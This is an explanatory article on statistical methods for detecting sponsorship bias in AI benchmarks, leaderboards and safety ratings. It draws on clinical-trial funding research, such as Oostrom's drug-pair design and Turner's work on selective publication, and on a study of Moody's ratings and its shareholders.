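# Statistical methods for detecting sponsorship bias in AI benchmarks and ratings

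## What is sponsorship bias, and how are AI evaluators tied to developers?

Sponsorship bias, or the funding effect, is a systematic shift of a study's results toward the interests of whoever funds or controls the study. The best-known cases come from research on tobacco, chemicals and drugs, where manufacturers pay for many of the studies of their own products. Similarly, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models fund, part-own or supply many of the organisations that test those models. Buyers rely on the test results because they cannot easily check a model's abilities themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, classing AI among the goods whose quality customers have to take on trust. The statistical problem is to find out whether the ties between developers and evaluators raise the developers' scores, and by how much.

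Philosophers of science define sponsorship bias by its causes. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of industry's role in language-technology research, quotes Wilholt's account of preference bias, in which a result "unduly reflects the researchers' preference for it over other possible results". It also cites Reutlinger's view that sponsorship bias leads researchers to support dubious claims with insufficient evidence. To apply these definitions, someone has to judge what is undue or insufficient. A shift in scores is easier to work with because a statistician can estimate its size.

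Such a shift can occur without fraud, meaning the invention or alteration of data. An evaluator who grades every answer honestly can still favour a sponsor through the choice of tasks, the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts allowed or the decision to publish. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that designers may pick examples that suit particular kinds of model "intentionally or not". No statistical test of scores will show whether the choice was intentional.

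Bias also differs from random error in that averaging over more tests does not shrink it. A model's score varies randomly from run to run and with the sample of questions, but this variation raises scores about as often as it lowers them, so it tends to cancel out as more tests are averaged.

Sponsorship bias occurs when an evaluator builds or grades a test differently because of who is paying. It is hardest to distinguish from a sponsor's honest choice of what to fund. A developer whose model writes good code has good reason to pay for a coding test. If the test is sound, the high score is correct, and an evaluator with no sponsor would have found the same. Sponsored tests will then show higher scores than unsponsored ones, even though no single score is biased. Readers may still overrate the model if they take the published tests as a fair sample of its abilities.

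### What evaluators produce, and who pays for it

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) and *Benchmarking is Broken* both define a benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric, such as a thousand mathematics problems and the percentage that a model solves. University groups, nonprofits and companies all write benchmarks. Many began in industry and centre on tasks of high economic value, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the literature on AI evaluation. Running a benchmark can be cheap. Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, paid $245.99 in model-use charges for *IBIB* (2026), in which its employees rank eleven outside systems, several of them from competitors. The paper discloses this conflict of interest and omits Iterate.ai's own results, so any commercial benefit would come from competitors scoring low.

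A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, either by benchmark scores or by votes. The most cited one is Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A user sees two anonymous answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one. Arena is free to the public, but model developers and other businesses pay for detailed analyses drawn from the same community of voters. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put this income at $100 million a year, eight months after the paid service began. Arena charges these customers by usage, which the research firm Sacra itemises as evaluation campaigns, model-against-model battles, votes and prompts.

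Design Arena applies a similar method to websites, images, games and other creative work, with four anonymous models competing at a time. Sacra estimates that it reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026 with about ten employees. Most of the revenue comes from developers of the most advanced models, who buy private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmarking on the day of a launch.

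Scale AI labelled training data for developers before it began ranking models. *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that the company's SEAL Showdown leaderboard relies on unpaid voters, who get free use of expensive models in return. Scale also still writes benchmarks. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presents one, made with a Singaporean government agency, that tests 19 models on 1,860 legal scenarios.

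Artificial Analysis, which calls itself an independent benchmarking company, publishes comparisons of more than 500 models and the cloud services that run them. It says its commercial work consists of market intelligence, strategic advice, data services and custom benchmarking for companies.

A safety rating is a judgment of how risky a model or product is, based on tests, expert review or both. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", Claude "moderate risk" and Grok "unacceptable risk", as Tech Policy Press reported. Other safety evaluators issue long reports instead of labels. Donations fund much of this work, and developers' fees fund some.

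### Seven kinds of tie

A tie is any link between an evaluator and a developer that could bias a result. Direct funding is the most obvious kind. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media launched in May 2026, takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media (2026) states that some of the funders make products the institute tests, and claims sole responsibility for its standards and results.

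Equity can tie evaluators to developers in several ways. Meta paid around $15 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Scale's interim chief executive said that Meta had been a customer since 2019 and would get no preferential access. An evaluator can also hold shares itself. The research group Epoch AI keeps part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, according to its *Funders* page. An evaluator and a developer can also share an investor. The venture firm Lightspeed, an investor in Arena according to The Next Web, led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

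Commercial leaderboards depend on business from AI developers. *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, a press release from Arena under its earlier name, lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use its evaluations. The nonprofit Epoch AI has developers as customers too, and lists engagements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026 and earlier ones with xAI and Anthropic. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain that when developers can choose among evaluators, every evaluator has a reason to be lenient, since leniency wins repeat business.

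The need for access can tie an evaluator to developers even if it takes no money from them. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether developers might lose control of their AI agents, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Its founder, Barnes, has listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise, including the offer of a silent exit to participants.

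Staff move between AI evaluators and developers in both directions. Axios reported that Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta as part of the 2025 deal. John Giannandrea, who led AI work at Google and then at Apple, now advises Common Sense Media's institute. People who have not moved may still expect to do so, and Barnes notes that METR competes with the developers for researchers.

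Shared test items can raise a score even if the evaluator does nothing wrong, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Leaderboards create a similar but looser tie. Design Arena's terms let it pass users' content to model providers for benchmarking and model improvement, according to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*. Sacra's *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure* reports that Arena has shared some user feedback with developers for pre-release testing since March 2024.

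The last tie between evaluators and developers is in the grading. Many benchmarks use a developer's language model, called an AI judge, to grade models' answers. MT-Bench, a 2023 test of conversation, used OpenAI's GPT-4 as its judge while also testing GPT-4.

These ties can overlap, which makes the cause of a bias hard to identify. Meta partly owns Scale AI, is its customer and employs its former chief executive, so a shift in Meta's favour would not show which tie had caused it. Bias is also hard to detect when a leaderboard has every large developer as a customer. If it inflated all their scores equally, their order would not change, and the bias would be visible only in a comparison with developers that are not customers, or with another evaluator.

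### The case for ties

Evaluators who accept such ties say that good testing is impossible without them. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that developers control almost all the data, logs and deep access to their models. An outsider with less access may miss or overestimate a dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, argues that outside assessors can confirm a developer's safety claims, bring independent methods and add expertise.

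Philanthropic funding for independent assessment is unpredictable and too small, according to an essay in Tech Policy Press that proposed having developers pay into a common fund. Kalkar and colleagues think developers should pay because they create the risks, profit from them and know the most about them. But in their scheme, a separate administrator collects the fees and picks the evaluator, so developers have no say in who does the testing.

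Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends direct payment for now. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and recuses staff with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. These rules bar explicit payment for a favorable result, but they do not remove the hope of another contract.

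Epoch AI says it prefers partners it can learn from and partners who make important decisions about AI, since those decision-makers give useful feedback. It also asks for full editorial independence over whatever it publishes. Research on universities offers some support for the idea that industry ties can help research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that academics with industry funding publish more. However, the funding may not be the cause, since companies may choose to fund academics who are already more productive.

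If the defenders of ties between evaluators and developers are right, these ties will sometimes raise scores by improving the tests. An evaluator with the developer's help may run a model with the right settings and enough computing time in cases where an outsider would set it up badly. The evaluator with ties to the developer then reports a score that is both higher and more accurate than the outsider's.

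### The counterfactual question

Every test of sponsorship bias tries to answer one question: what would this model have scored had the evaluator had no tie to its developer? Write Y(1) for the score the model receives from the tied evaluator, and Y(0) for the score the same evaluator would have given it without the tie. The tie effect is the difference,

τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody observes one model's score on the same test both with and without the funding. A mild safety rating for a funder's product therefore does not prove favour, and even a harsh one may reflect favour, because the rating might have been harsher without the funding. The score without funding, Y(0), has to be estimated from other data, and the methods differ mainly in which data they use.

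Simply comparing tied results with untied ones can mislead. Suppose the developer of Model A funds Evaluator 1, and no other ties exist. The scores below are invented.

| | Evaluator 1 (tied to A's developer) | Evaluator 2 (no ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 66 | 60 |

The tied result is 80 and the three untied results average about 65, a gap of nearly 15 points. Most of the gap is unrelated to the tie. Model A beats Model B by 10 points at Evaluator 2, which has no stake in either model, so A is probably the better model. Model B, which has no tie to either evaluator, scores 6 points higher at Evaluator 1 than at Evaluator 2, so Evaluator 1 probably sets the easier test. Model quality and test difficulty are confounders, meaning that they vary along with the tie and could produce the same pattern without it.

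Fixed effects deal with both. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each model or each evaluator, which removes its average level from the comparison. In symbols, the score of model m at evaluator e is

y(m,e) = α(m) + γ(e) + τ·T(m,e) + ε(m,e),

where α(m) is the model's constant, γ(e) the evaluator's, T(m,e) equals 1 if a tie exists and 0 otherwise, and ε(m,e) is random error. Take Evaluator 2 as the baseline. Model A's constant is then 70, Model B's is 60, and Evaluator 1 adds 6. Without a tie, Model A should have scored 70 + 6 = 76 at Evaluator 1. That is the estimate of the missing Y(0), and the actual 80 exceeds it by 4.

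Difference-in-differences reaches the same figure by subtraction. It takes the gap between two groups in one condition and subtracts the gap between them in another. Model A leads by 14 points at the tied evaluator and by 10 at the untied one:

(80 − 66) − (70 − 60) = 4.

The estimate assumes that A's lead over B would have been the same at both evaluators if there had been no tie. This assumption can fail if Evaluator 1 tests coding and Model A is especially strong at coding. The extra 4 points may then reflect skill, and the sponsor may have only funded a test it expected to do well on. Model fixed effects remove A's general quality but not its strengths on particular tasks. The assumption can also fail when scores have a ceiling, because the gap between two good models narrows as both approach 100%.

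The estimate also can't show whether Model A was marked up or Model B was marked down. The four numbers would be the same if Evaluator 1's test were 10 points easier than Evaluator 2's and Evaluator 1 scored Model A fairly but marked Model B down by 4. For a developer that wants to lead the ranking, a penalty for its rival helps as much as an equal bonus for its own model.

The 4 points could still be due to chance. The statistical model above estimates four constants (two for the AI models, one for Evaluator 1 and one for the tie effect) from only four scores, so it fits perfectly and can't show whether 4 points is more than the usual variation between runs. Estimating that variation takes repeated runs or more AI models and evaluators, and some of the added model-evaluator pairs must have no tie.

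## What has medical research found about industry funding?

Clinical trials suit the study of sponsorship bias because drug companies, governments and universities often test the same drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviews 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues wrote it for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

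They reported most of their findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio divides the share of one group that has some property by the share of another group that has it:

risk ratio = (share of sponsored studies with a favourable result) ÷ (share of other studies with a favourable result).

A ratio of 1 means no difference. Lundh and colleagues found a ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) for favourable results on efficacy (how well a product works). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The ratio for favourable conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If they matched in 60 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 50 of every 100 sponsored ones.

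The risk ratio of 1.27 compares how often studies had favourable results, so it does not mean that sponsored drugs looked 27% more effective. Differences in trial size could produce part of the gap, because such comparisons usually treat a result as favourable if it is statistically significant, and a large trial of an effective drug will reach significance more often than a small one. Nineteen of the papers reported the size of the drugs' effects, but in forms too different for the reviewers to combine.

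Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on the standard checks for bias. They found no difference in how well the studies randomised patients, concealed upcoming assignments from the staff enrolling patients, followed patients up or avoided selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps patients or staff from knowing who receives which treatment (risk ratio 1.25). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that these checks cannot explain.

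A checklist can miss such a bias because it grades how carefully researchers carried out a single trial. A perfectly randomised and blinded trial can still compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Reviewers who work from journal articles also cannot grade a trial that was never published in a journal. When a trial is published, readers without the original plan will struggle to see that the researchers switched to a more favourable outcome.

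### Better drugs and weaker comparators

The main objection to Cochrane's ratios is that sponsored and independent studies differ in more than their funding. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million, so a company has good reason to pay only for trials of drugs it expects to succeed. The company also chooses the comparator, the treatment its drug is tested against. Drug quality and comparator strength are therefore confounders.

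*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. Companies could have reached these rates by cheating or by backing good drugs, and a simple count of wins can't distinguish between the two.

Oostrom, an economist, found both kinds of selection in trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Companies tended to test more effective drugs than governments and academics did. They also tested any given drug against weaker competition. Oostrom's appendix measures how well each comparator performed in other trials, and finds that the comparators in sponsored trials were 0.13 standard deviations less effective. (A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread.)

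### The same drugs under different funders

Her solution was to compare trials of the same drugs that had different funders. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then paid for trials of it against Prozac, which Eli Lilly made. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Neither the quality of Effexor nor the choice of comparator can explain this difference, because both drugs were the same throughout.

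Oostrom applied this idea to 509 published trials with 1,215 treatment arms. An arm is a group of patients who receive the same treatment. She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed one of its authors, supplied the data through its website or appeared in the acknowledgements or conflict-of-interest statement.

Her comparison of the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo shows the method. A patient responded to treatment if their depression score fell by at least half. In sponsored trials, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded and 31% of those on the placebo did, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the unsponsored comparison the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The difference-in-differences is

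(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points.

This is the same calculation as in the invented AI leaderboard, with paroxetine as Model A and the placebo as Model B. Subtracting the placebo group's response removes the effect of anything that raised both groups' responses equally, such as milder illness or more attentive staff.

The paroxetine figure is less solid than it looks, because 29 sponsored arms stand against a single unsponsored one. Oostrom's appendix gives the numbers for all five drugs that had both kinds of trial against a placebo:

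| Drug | Lead over placebo when sponsored (points) | Lead when not sponsored (points) | Difference (points) | Sponsored and unsponsored arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | 16.0 | 2.4 | 13.7 | 29 and 1 |
| Sertraline | 9.9 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 11 and 2 |
| Trazodone | 30.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 6 and 1 |
| Citalopram | 16.0 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 4 and 1 |
| Amitriptyline | 28.6 | 32.5 | −3.9 | 1 and 3 |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) No row is convincing on its own. The evidence is the repeated pattern, with a positive difference for four of these five drugs, 18 of 25 comparisons between two antidepressants and nine of 12 between two antipsychotics.

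### Oostrom's regression

To combine all these comparisons into one estimate, Oostrom used the regression

y(i,j) = α + β·Sponsor(i,j) + γ·X(i,j) + G(d,p) + ε(i,j).

Its terms are as follows:

- y(i,j) is the efficacy of arm i in trial j, usually measured relative to the placebo or, if there was none, to the least effective arm. Oostrom put it in standard deviations so that she could combine the depression and schizophrenia scales.
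- α is an overall constant.
- Sponsor(i,j) equals 1 if arm i had a sponsor in trial j, and 0 if it did not.
- β is the sponsorship effect, the counterpart of the tie effect τ.
- X(i,j) records which symptom scale the trial used and the decade in which it appeared, and γ holds the effects of these.
- G(d,p) is a fixed effect for each drug d within each pair of drugs p. Paroxetine has one constant when its partner is a placebo and another when its partner is Prozac.
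- ε(i,j) is random error. Oostrom allowed for the fact that arms of one trial share many of the same accidents, so that a three-arm trial does not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

G(d,p) is a separate constant for each drug in each pair, which controls for the possibility that sponsors test better drugs or choose weaker comparators. A constant for each drug alone would adjust for the drug's average quality but not for the advantage of a weak comparator. With G(d,p), β is estimated only from arms that tested the same drug in the same pair under different funding. Pairs whose funding never varied don't contribute to the estimate, which leaves 348 of the 509 trials.

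The estimated β was 0.17 standard deviations (standard error 0.05), about half the average arm's advantage over its comparator, which was 0.35 standard deviations. A sponsored arm was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, on a base of 24%, and 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective arm in its trial, on a base of 39%.

When Oostrom did not subtract the comparator's performance, the effect rose to 0.26, because sponsored trials had reported better outcomes for the weakest arm too. An analyst who looked only at the sponsored drug would have mistaken these generally better results for favouritism towards that drug.

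### When both sides have a sponsor

Oostrom estimated the effect separately for drug pairs that had at least one unsponsored trial and for pairs that only industry had tested. It was 0.16 standard deviations (standard error 0.06) in the first group and 0.25 (standard error 0.11) in the second. We would expect a larger effect in the second group if companies both favor their own drugs and disadvantage their rivals', because both funders have an interest in which drug wins when a rival company, rather than an independent body, runs the comparison trial. However, the standard errors are too large to establish that the two estimates differ.

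Trials between rival drugs can also contradict each other. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the trials. Good choices about which drugs to fund might explain a high win rate, but not the circular results in the title, because the better of two drugs should win whoever pays for the trial. Heres and colleagues identified doses, the criteria for admitting patients and the wording of findings as possible sources of the bias.

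Circular rankings can also arise without sponsorship bias if the trials enrolled different kinds of patients and each drug suits a different kind. Rankings of AI models likewise change when the tasks change. Contradictory rankings are therefore a reason to compare the tests' designs before blaming the sponsors.

### Trials that never reached a journal

The strongest evidence about how sponsored results become too favourable comes from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA requires companies to register every trial they intend to use to support a drug, state in advance how they will analyse it, and later submit the results with the raw data. The files therefore include trials that were never published.

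*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were not published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

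In the 11 recast trials, the drug had not significantly beaten the placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance. Nine of the articles left that outcome out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. This selective reporting and the missing trials together raised the drugs' apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.41 standard deviations, an increase of 32%. The increase varied from 11% to 69% between drugs, so a reader could not have corrected for it by reducing every drug's reported effect by the same percentage.

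Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the papers or journals had rejected them. Their sample also contained only trials that companies had submitted to the FDA, so it could not show whether academics withhold as many failures. Oostrom could make that comparison because she had results from 77 unpublished trials. An extra standard deviation of efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication for sponsored arms, compared with 3 points for unsponsored arms, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If journals had simply been rejecting weak results, the unsponsored arms should have shown a similar pattern.

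The share of the sponsorship effect that comes from missing trials is harder to estimate, because most of those trials are missing from Oostrom's data too. When she added the 77 unpublished trials to her sample once each, the effect fell by 20%. She then checked 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found that her sample contained results for only 23% of them, which suggested that about three trials were missing for every one she had. When she repeated the unpublished trials until the whole sample was four times as large, the effect fell by about 90%.

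That last figure supports the view that selective publication explains most of the effect, but only under the strong assumption that trials nobody outside the companies has seen had results similar to those of the known unpublished trials, each of which is counted 19 times to stand in for them. If the unseen trials had better results than the 77, selective publication explains less of the effect. Oostrom calls the calculation a back-of-the-envelope exercise. Statisticians can also test for missing results using only the published record, but Turner and colleagues warned that no such test is known to work reliably.

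### Does preregistration help?

Preregistration means announcing a trial and its planned outcomes before enrolling patients. From 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish trials that were not preregistered. If selective publication causes most of the bias, preregistration should reduce it, because outsiders can see which trials were not published and which outcomes changed.

Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later trials, a statistically significant drop. She also found an effect of 0.19 standard deviations in trials without preregistration and about zero in preregistered trials. This second difference is significant only at the 10% level, partly because just 12% of the trial arms in her sample came from preregistered trials.

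Oostrom could not isolate the effect of preregistration because a 2007 US law required many trials to report results, and expectations of openness rose generally in the same years. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* compares registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments within the same meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results). Unregistered trials reported somewhat larger effects, but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison does not separate trials by funder, so it does not test whether registration restrains sponsors in particular.

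Preregistration also does not force anyone to publish. According to Oostrom, only about a quarter of preregistered trials report results, and a registry of AI evaluations could have the same weakness. But a registry does list the tests that took place, and without that list nobody can count how many results are missing.

### What Oostrom's design assumes

Oostrom's estimate measures the effect of funding only if trials of the same pair of drugs were equally fair tests under different funders. Timing could have made them unequal, because within a pair the sponsored trials came about four years earlier on average. Some drugs win approval partly because of lucky early results, and later trials of those drugs would look worse whoever paid for them. When Oostrom controlled for the time since approval, β fell from 0.17 to 0.14, so this kind of luck could explain some of the effect but not most.

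Differences in trial design could also explain the effect. Controlling for the trials' size, length and dose, and for the patients' age, sex, initial illness and dropout rate, left β at 0.16. Oostrom also estimated that these features alone would predict an effect 4% as large as the actual one, but the confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still matter a good deal. Her data also leave out some features, such as the patients' other illnesses, how willing they were to keep taking the drug and how closely staff monitored them. Any part of the effect that missing trials do not explain may come from these omitted features, manipulated data or noise in the estimates.

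Her results also come mainly from older drugs. Among antidepressants that did not yet face generic competition, she found no pair whose funding varied across trials. Her method therefore could not check the drugs with the most money at stake. The same problem applies to a new AI model as long as only its developer has tested it.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Research on statins, which lower cholesterol, shows how an apparent funding effect can disappear. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007) suggested that financial conflicts may influence the results of trials that compare one statin with another. Naci, Dias and Ades re-examined the question in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (2014), using a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons among many treatments. Sponsored and unsponsored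 trials differed on average by 1.77 milligrams of cholesterol per decilitre of blood, with an interval from −11.12 to 7.66. They concluded that real differences between statins at different doses explained the earlier gap.

Statins and antidepressants may differ because of how researchers measure success. A blood test measures cholesterol, while a psychiatrist or psychologist scores depression by observing the patient, which Oostrom notes leaves more leeway. Noisy measurements also make selective publication more useful to a company, because repeated trials of the same drug produce a wider range of results to choose from. By this reasoning, AI benchmarks with few questions or subjective grading are more vulnerable to sponsorship bias than long tests that software can grade.

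Animal studies of statins showed the opposite pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports an average effect of 1.99 in studies without industry funding and 0.73 in studies funded only by industry, though there were only three studies in the second group. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want a cautious answer, while an academic who hopes to publish a striking finding may not. The result is still consistent with sponsorship bias, since funders do not always want a high score.

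Some findings that industry funding has no effect come from weak tests. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of treatment effects in cardiovascular trials. But industry had funded 88% of the trials, and the paper says the remaining 12% may have been too few to reveal a link.

Cochrane's website still carries the 2017 version of its review, whose literature searches ended in 2015. A more recent project, which includes Lundh, compares similar trials within the same meta-analysis, which removes much of the confounding. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) combined eight such studies covering 2,725 trials, using a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens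 divided by the probability that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds of, say, a relapse with treatment by the odds without it. If the odds ratio is 0.72 in commercially funded trials and 0.80 in others, the ratio of odds ratios is 0.90, and the commercially funded trials show the larger benefit.

Nejstgaard and colleagues found an overall ratio of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06), which is consistent with no effect. The ratio was 1.06 in studies that looked only at who paid for the trial, but 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies that looked at the risk that the funder had influenced it, an exaggeration of about 12%. They had planned this comparison in advance but still called for confirmation. If the difference is confirmed, researchers who study AI evaluations should record who controlled the test and its publication as well as who paid for it.

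A larger study called COMFIT may settle the question. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe the study's database of 4,936 trials in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, and give a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from its largest component. However, 35% of the trials did not report who funded them.

Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that researchers should drop the idea of funding bias. In his view, nobody has identified a clear mechanism or shown that industry money systematically distorts results, and the term stigmatises research for being privately funded. The near-zero result for funding alone supports part of his case. His claim about mechanisms is harder to accept given Turner and colleagues' finding that company trials with poor results went unpublished or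 were published with a different main outcome.

### How a sponsor can shift a result

A sponsor can influence a trial's results through its design, without altering the data. Oostrom recounts a dispute over the herbal remedy St John's wort. An independent review in 1996 found that it worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold a competing antidepressant, later funded a trial that found no benefit for major depression. Critics replied that the trial had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even the remedy's strongest supporters did not expect it to help.

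The choice of comparator is harder to classify. Oostrom's regression treats it as a confounder and removes its effect, because she wanted to know how funding changes the result of a given comparison. But a company that picks a weak comparator also misleads anyone who takes the favorable result as proof that its drug is good. Her estimate of 0.17 excludes this way that sponsors can influence readers' beliefs.

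Misconduct during a trial leaves fewer traces. In interviews that Oostrom cites, trial managers described sponsors stopping trials early or interfering with enrolment and randomisation. Interpretation is easier to study because anyone can compare an article's conclusions with its data. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen et al., 2003) found that the odds of recommending the new drug as the treatment of choice were 5.3 times as high in trials with for-profit funding as in those with nonprofit funding. Neither the drugs' measured benefits nor their side effects appeared to explain the difference.

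Each of these mechanisms has a counterpart in AI evaluation:

| Mechanism | In drug trials | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Patients, doses or outcomes that suit the sponsor's drug | Tasks or prompts that suit the sponsor's model |
| Comparator | A weak rival drug, or a strong one at a poor dose | An outdated or badly configured rival model |
| Conduct | Stopping early, or interfering with enrolment | Extra attempts or computing time for one model |
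| Selective reporting | Unpublished trials and switched outcomes | Publishing only the best of several scores |
| Interpretation | Conclusions more favourable than the data | Announcing a lead that is within the margin of error |

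## How has favouritism been tested in ratings outside medicine?

A drug trial compares a few treatments, and the sponsor often designs the comparison. AI leaderboards and safety ratings are more like bond ratings and hotel reviews, where one rater grades many products and several raters often grade the same product. Oostrom had to compare different trials of the same pair of drugs, but when two agencies rate the same bond, researchers can subtract one rating from the other to remove the bond's quality from the comparison.

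### Moody's and its shareholders

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely companies are to repay their bonds. Moody's became a listed company in October 2000. Over the next ten years, two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of its shares. They also held large stakes in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. A better rating lets a company borrow more cheaply, so Moody's could benefit its own shareholders by rating those companies leniently.

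Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, examined the first ratings of 9,550 new bonds from 972 companies. They turned the letter grades into numbers from 1 (best) to 21 (worst), with each step counting as one notch, and subtracted Moody's number from S&P's. A positive difference means that Moody's was more generous. They called a bond "related" if its issuer had made up at least 0.25% of a shareholder's portfolio in each of the past four quarters, and that shareholder had held at least 5% of Moody's in each of the past twelve. In simplified form, their regression was

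S(b) − M(b) = α + β·Related(b) + γ·X(b) + ε(b).

S(b) and M(b) are the S&P and Moody's grades for bond b. Related(b) is 1 if the bond is related and 0 otherwise. X(b) contains the features of the bond and its issuer, the industry and the quarter, and γ gives their effects. The constant α accounts for any general difference in strictness between the agencies, β is the tie effect, and ε(b) is random error.

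The estimated β was 0.467 notches. Kedia and colleagues also found that each extra notch from Moody's was associated with an interest rate 0.26 percentage points lower. The average related company therefore saved about $400,000 a year on an average-sized bond.

The estimate from this design depends heavily on the control variables. Moody's was 0.62 notches more generous than S&P to companies linked to any large shareholder of Moody's, including short-term shareholders, and 0.08 notches more generous to all other companies. The raw difference-in-differences is 0.54 notches, but it fell to 0.21 with the controls.

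Kedia and colleagues ran the regression on each agency's grades separately to see whether Moody's was generous or S&P was harsh. Moody's graded related bonds 0.40 notches better than their features predicted, while S&P's grades for them showed no detectable difference. The favour was 0.73 notches for the tenth of related companies in which the shareholders had the largest stakes, and 0.42 for the rest. Companies linked only to short-term shareholders of Moody's got no detectable advantage.

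To test whether Berkshire and Davis had simply invested in companies that Moody's analysts also liked, the researchers looked at companies that the two firms had held both before and after Moody's listing. Moody's relative generosity to these companies was 0.09 notches before the tie existed (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.49 afterwards. Researchers could run the same check on any AI evaluator that had scored a developer's models before the two became connected.

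The weakest part of this check is its assumption that nothing else changed between Moody's and these companies when Moody's went public. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that Moody's became generally more generous to issuers after the listing, and more so to clients where its conflict of interest was greater. Comparing related bonds with unrelated ones removes the general shift, but if Berkshire's companies were also valuable clients, their fees could explain part of the 0.467.

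The sample also contains less independent evidence than its 9,550 bonds suggest. The 927 related bonds are all linked to two shareholders, who on average had 18 and 44 large holdings. Kedia and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for similarities between bonds from the same issuer. According to Forbes (2014), Moody's had argued that the bias found in their earlier study disappeared when one counted issuers instead of bonds. Researchers who count ten versions of one developer's model as ten cases would face the same objection.

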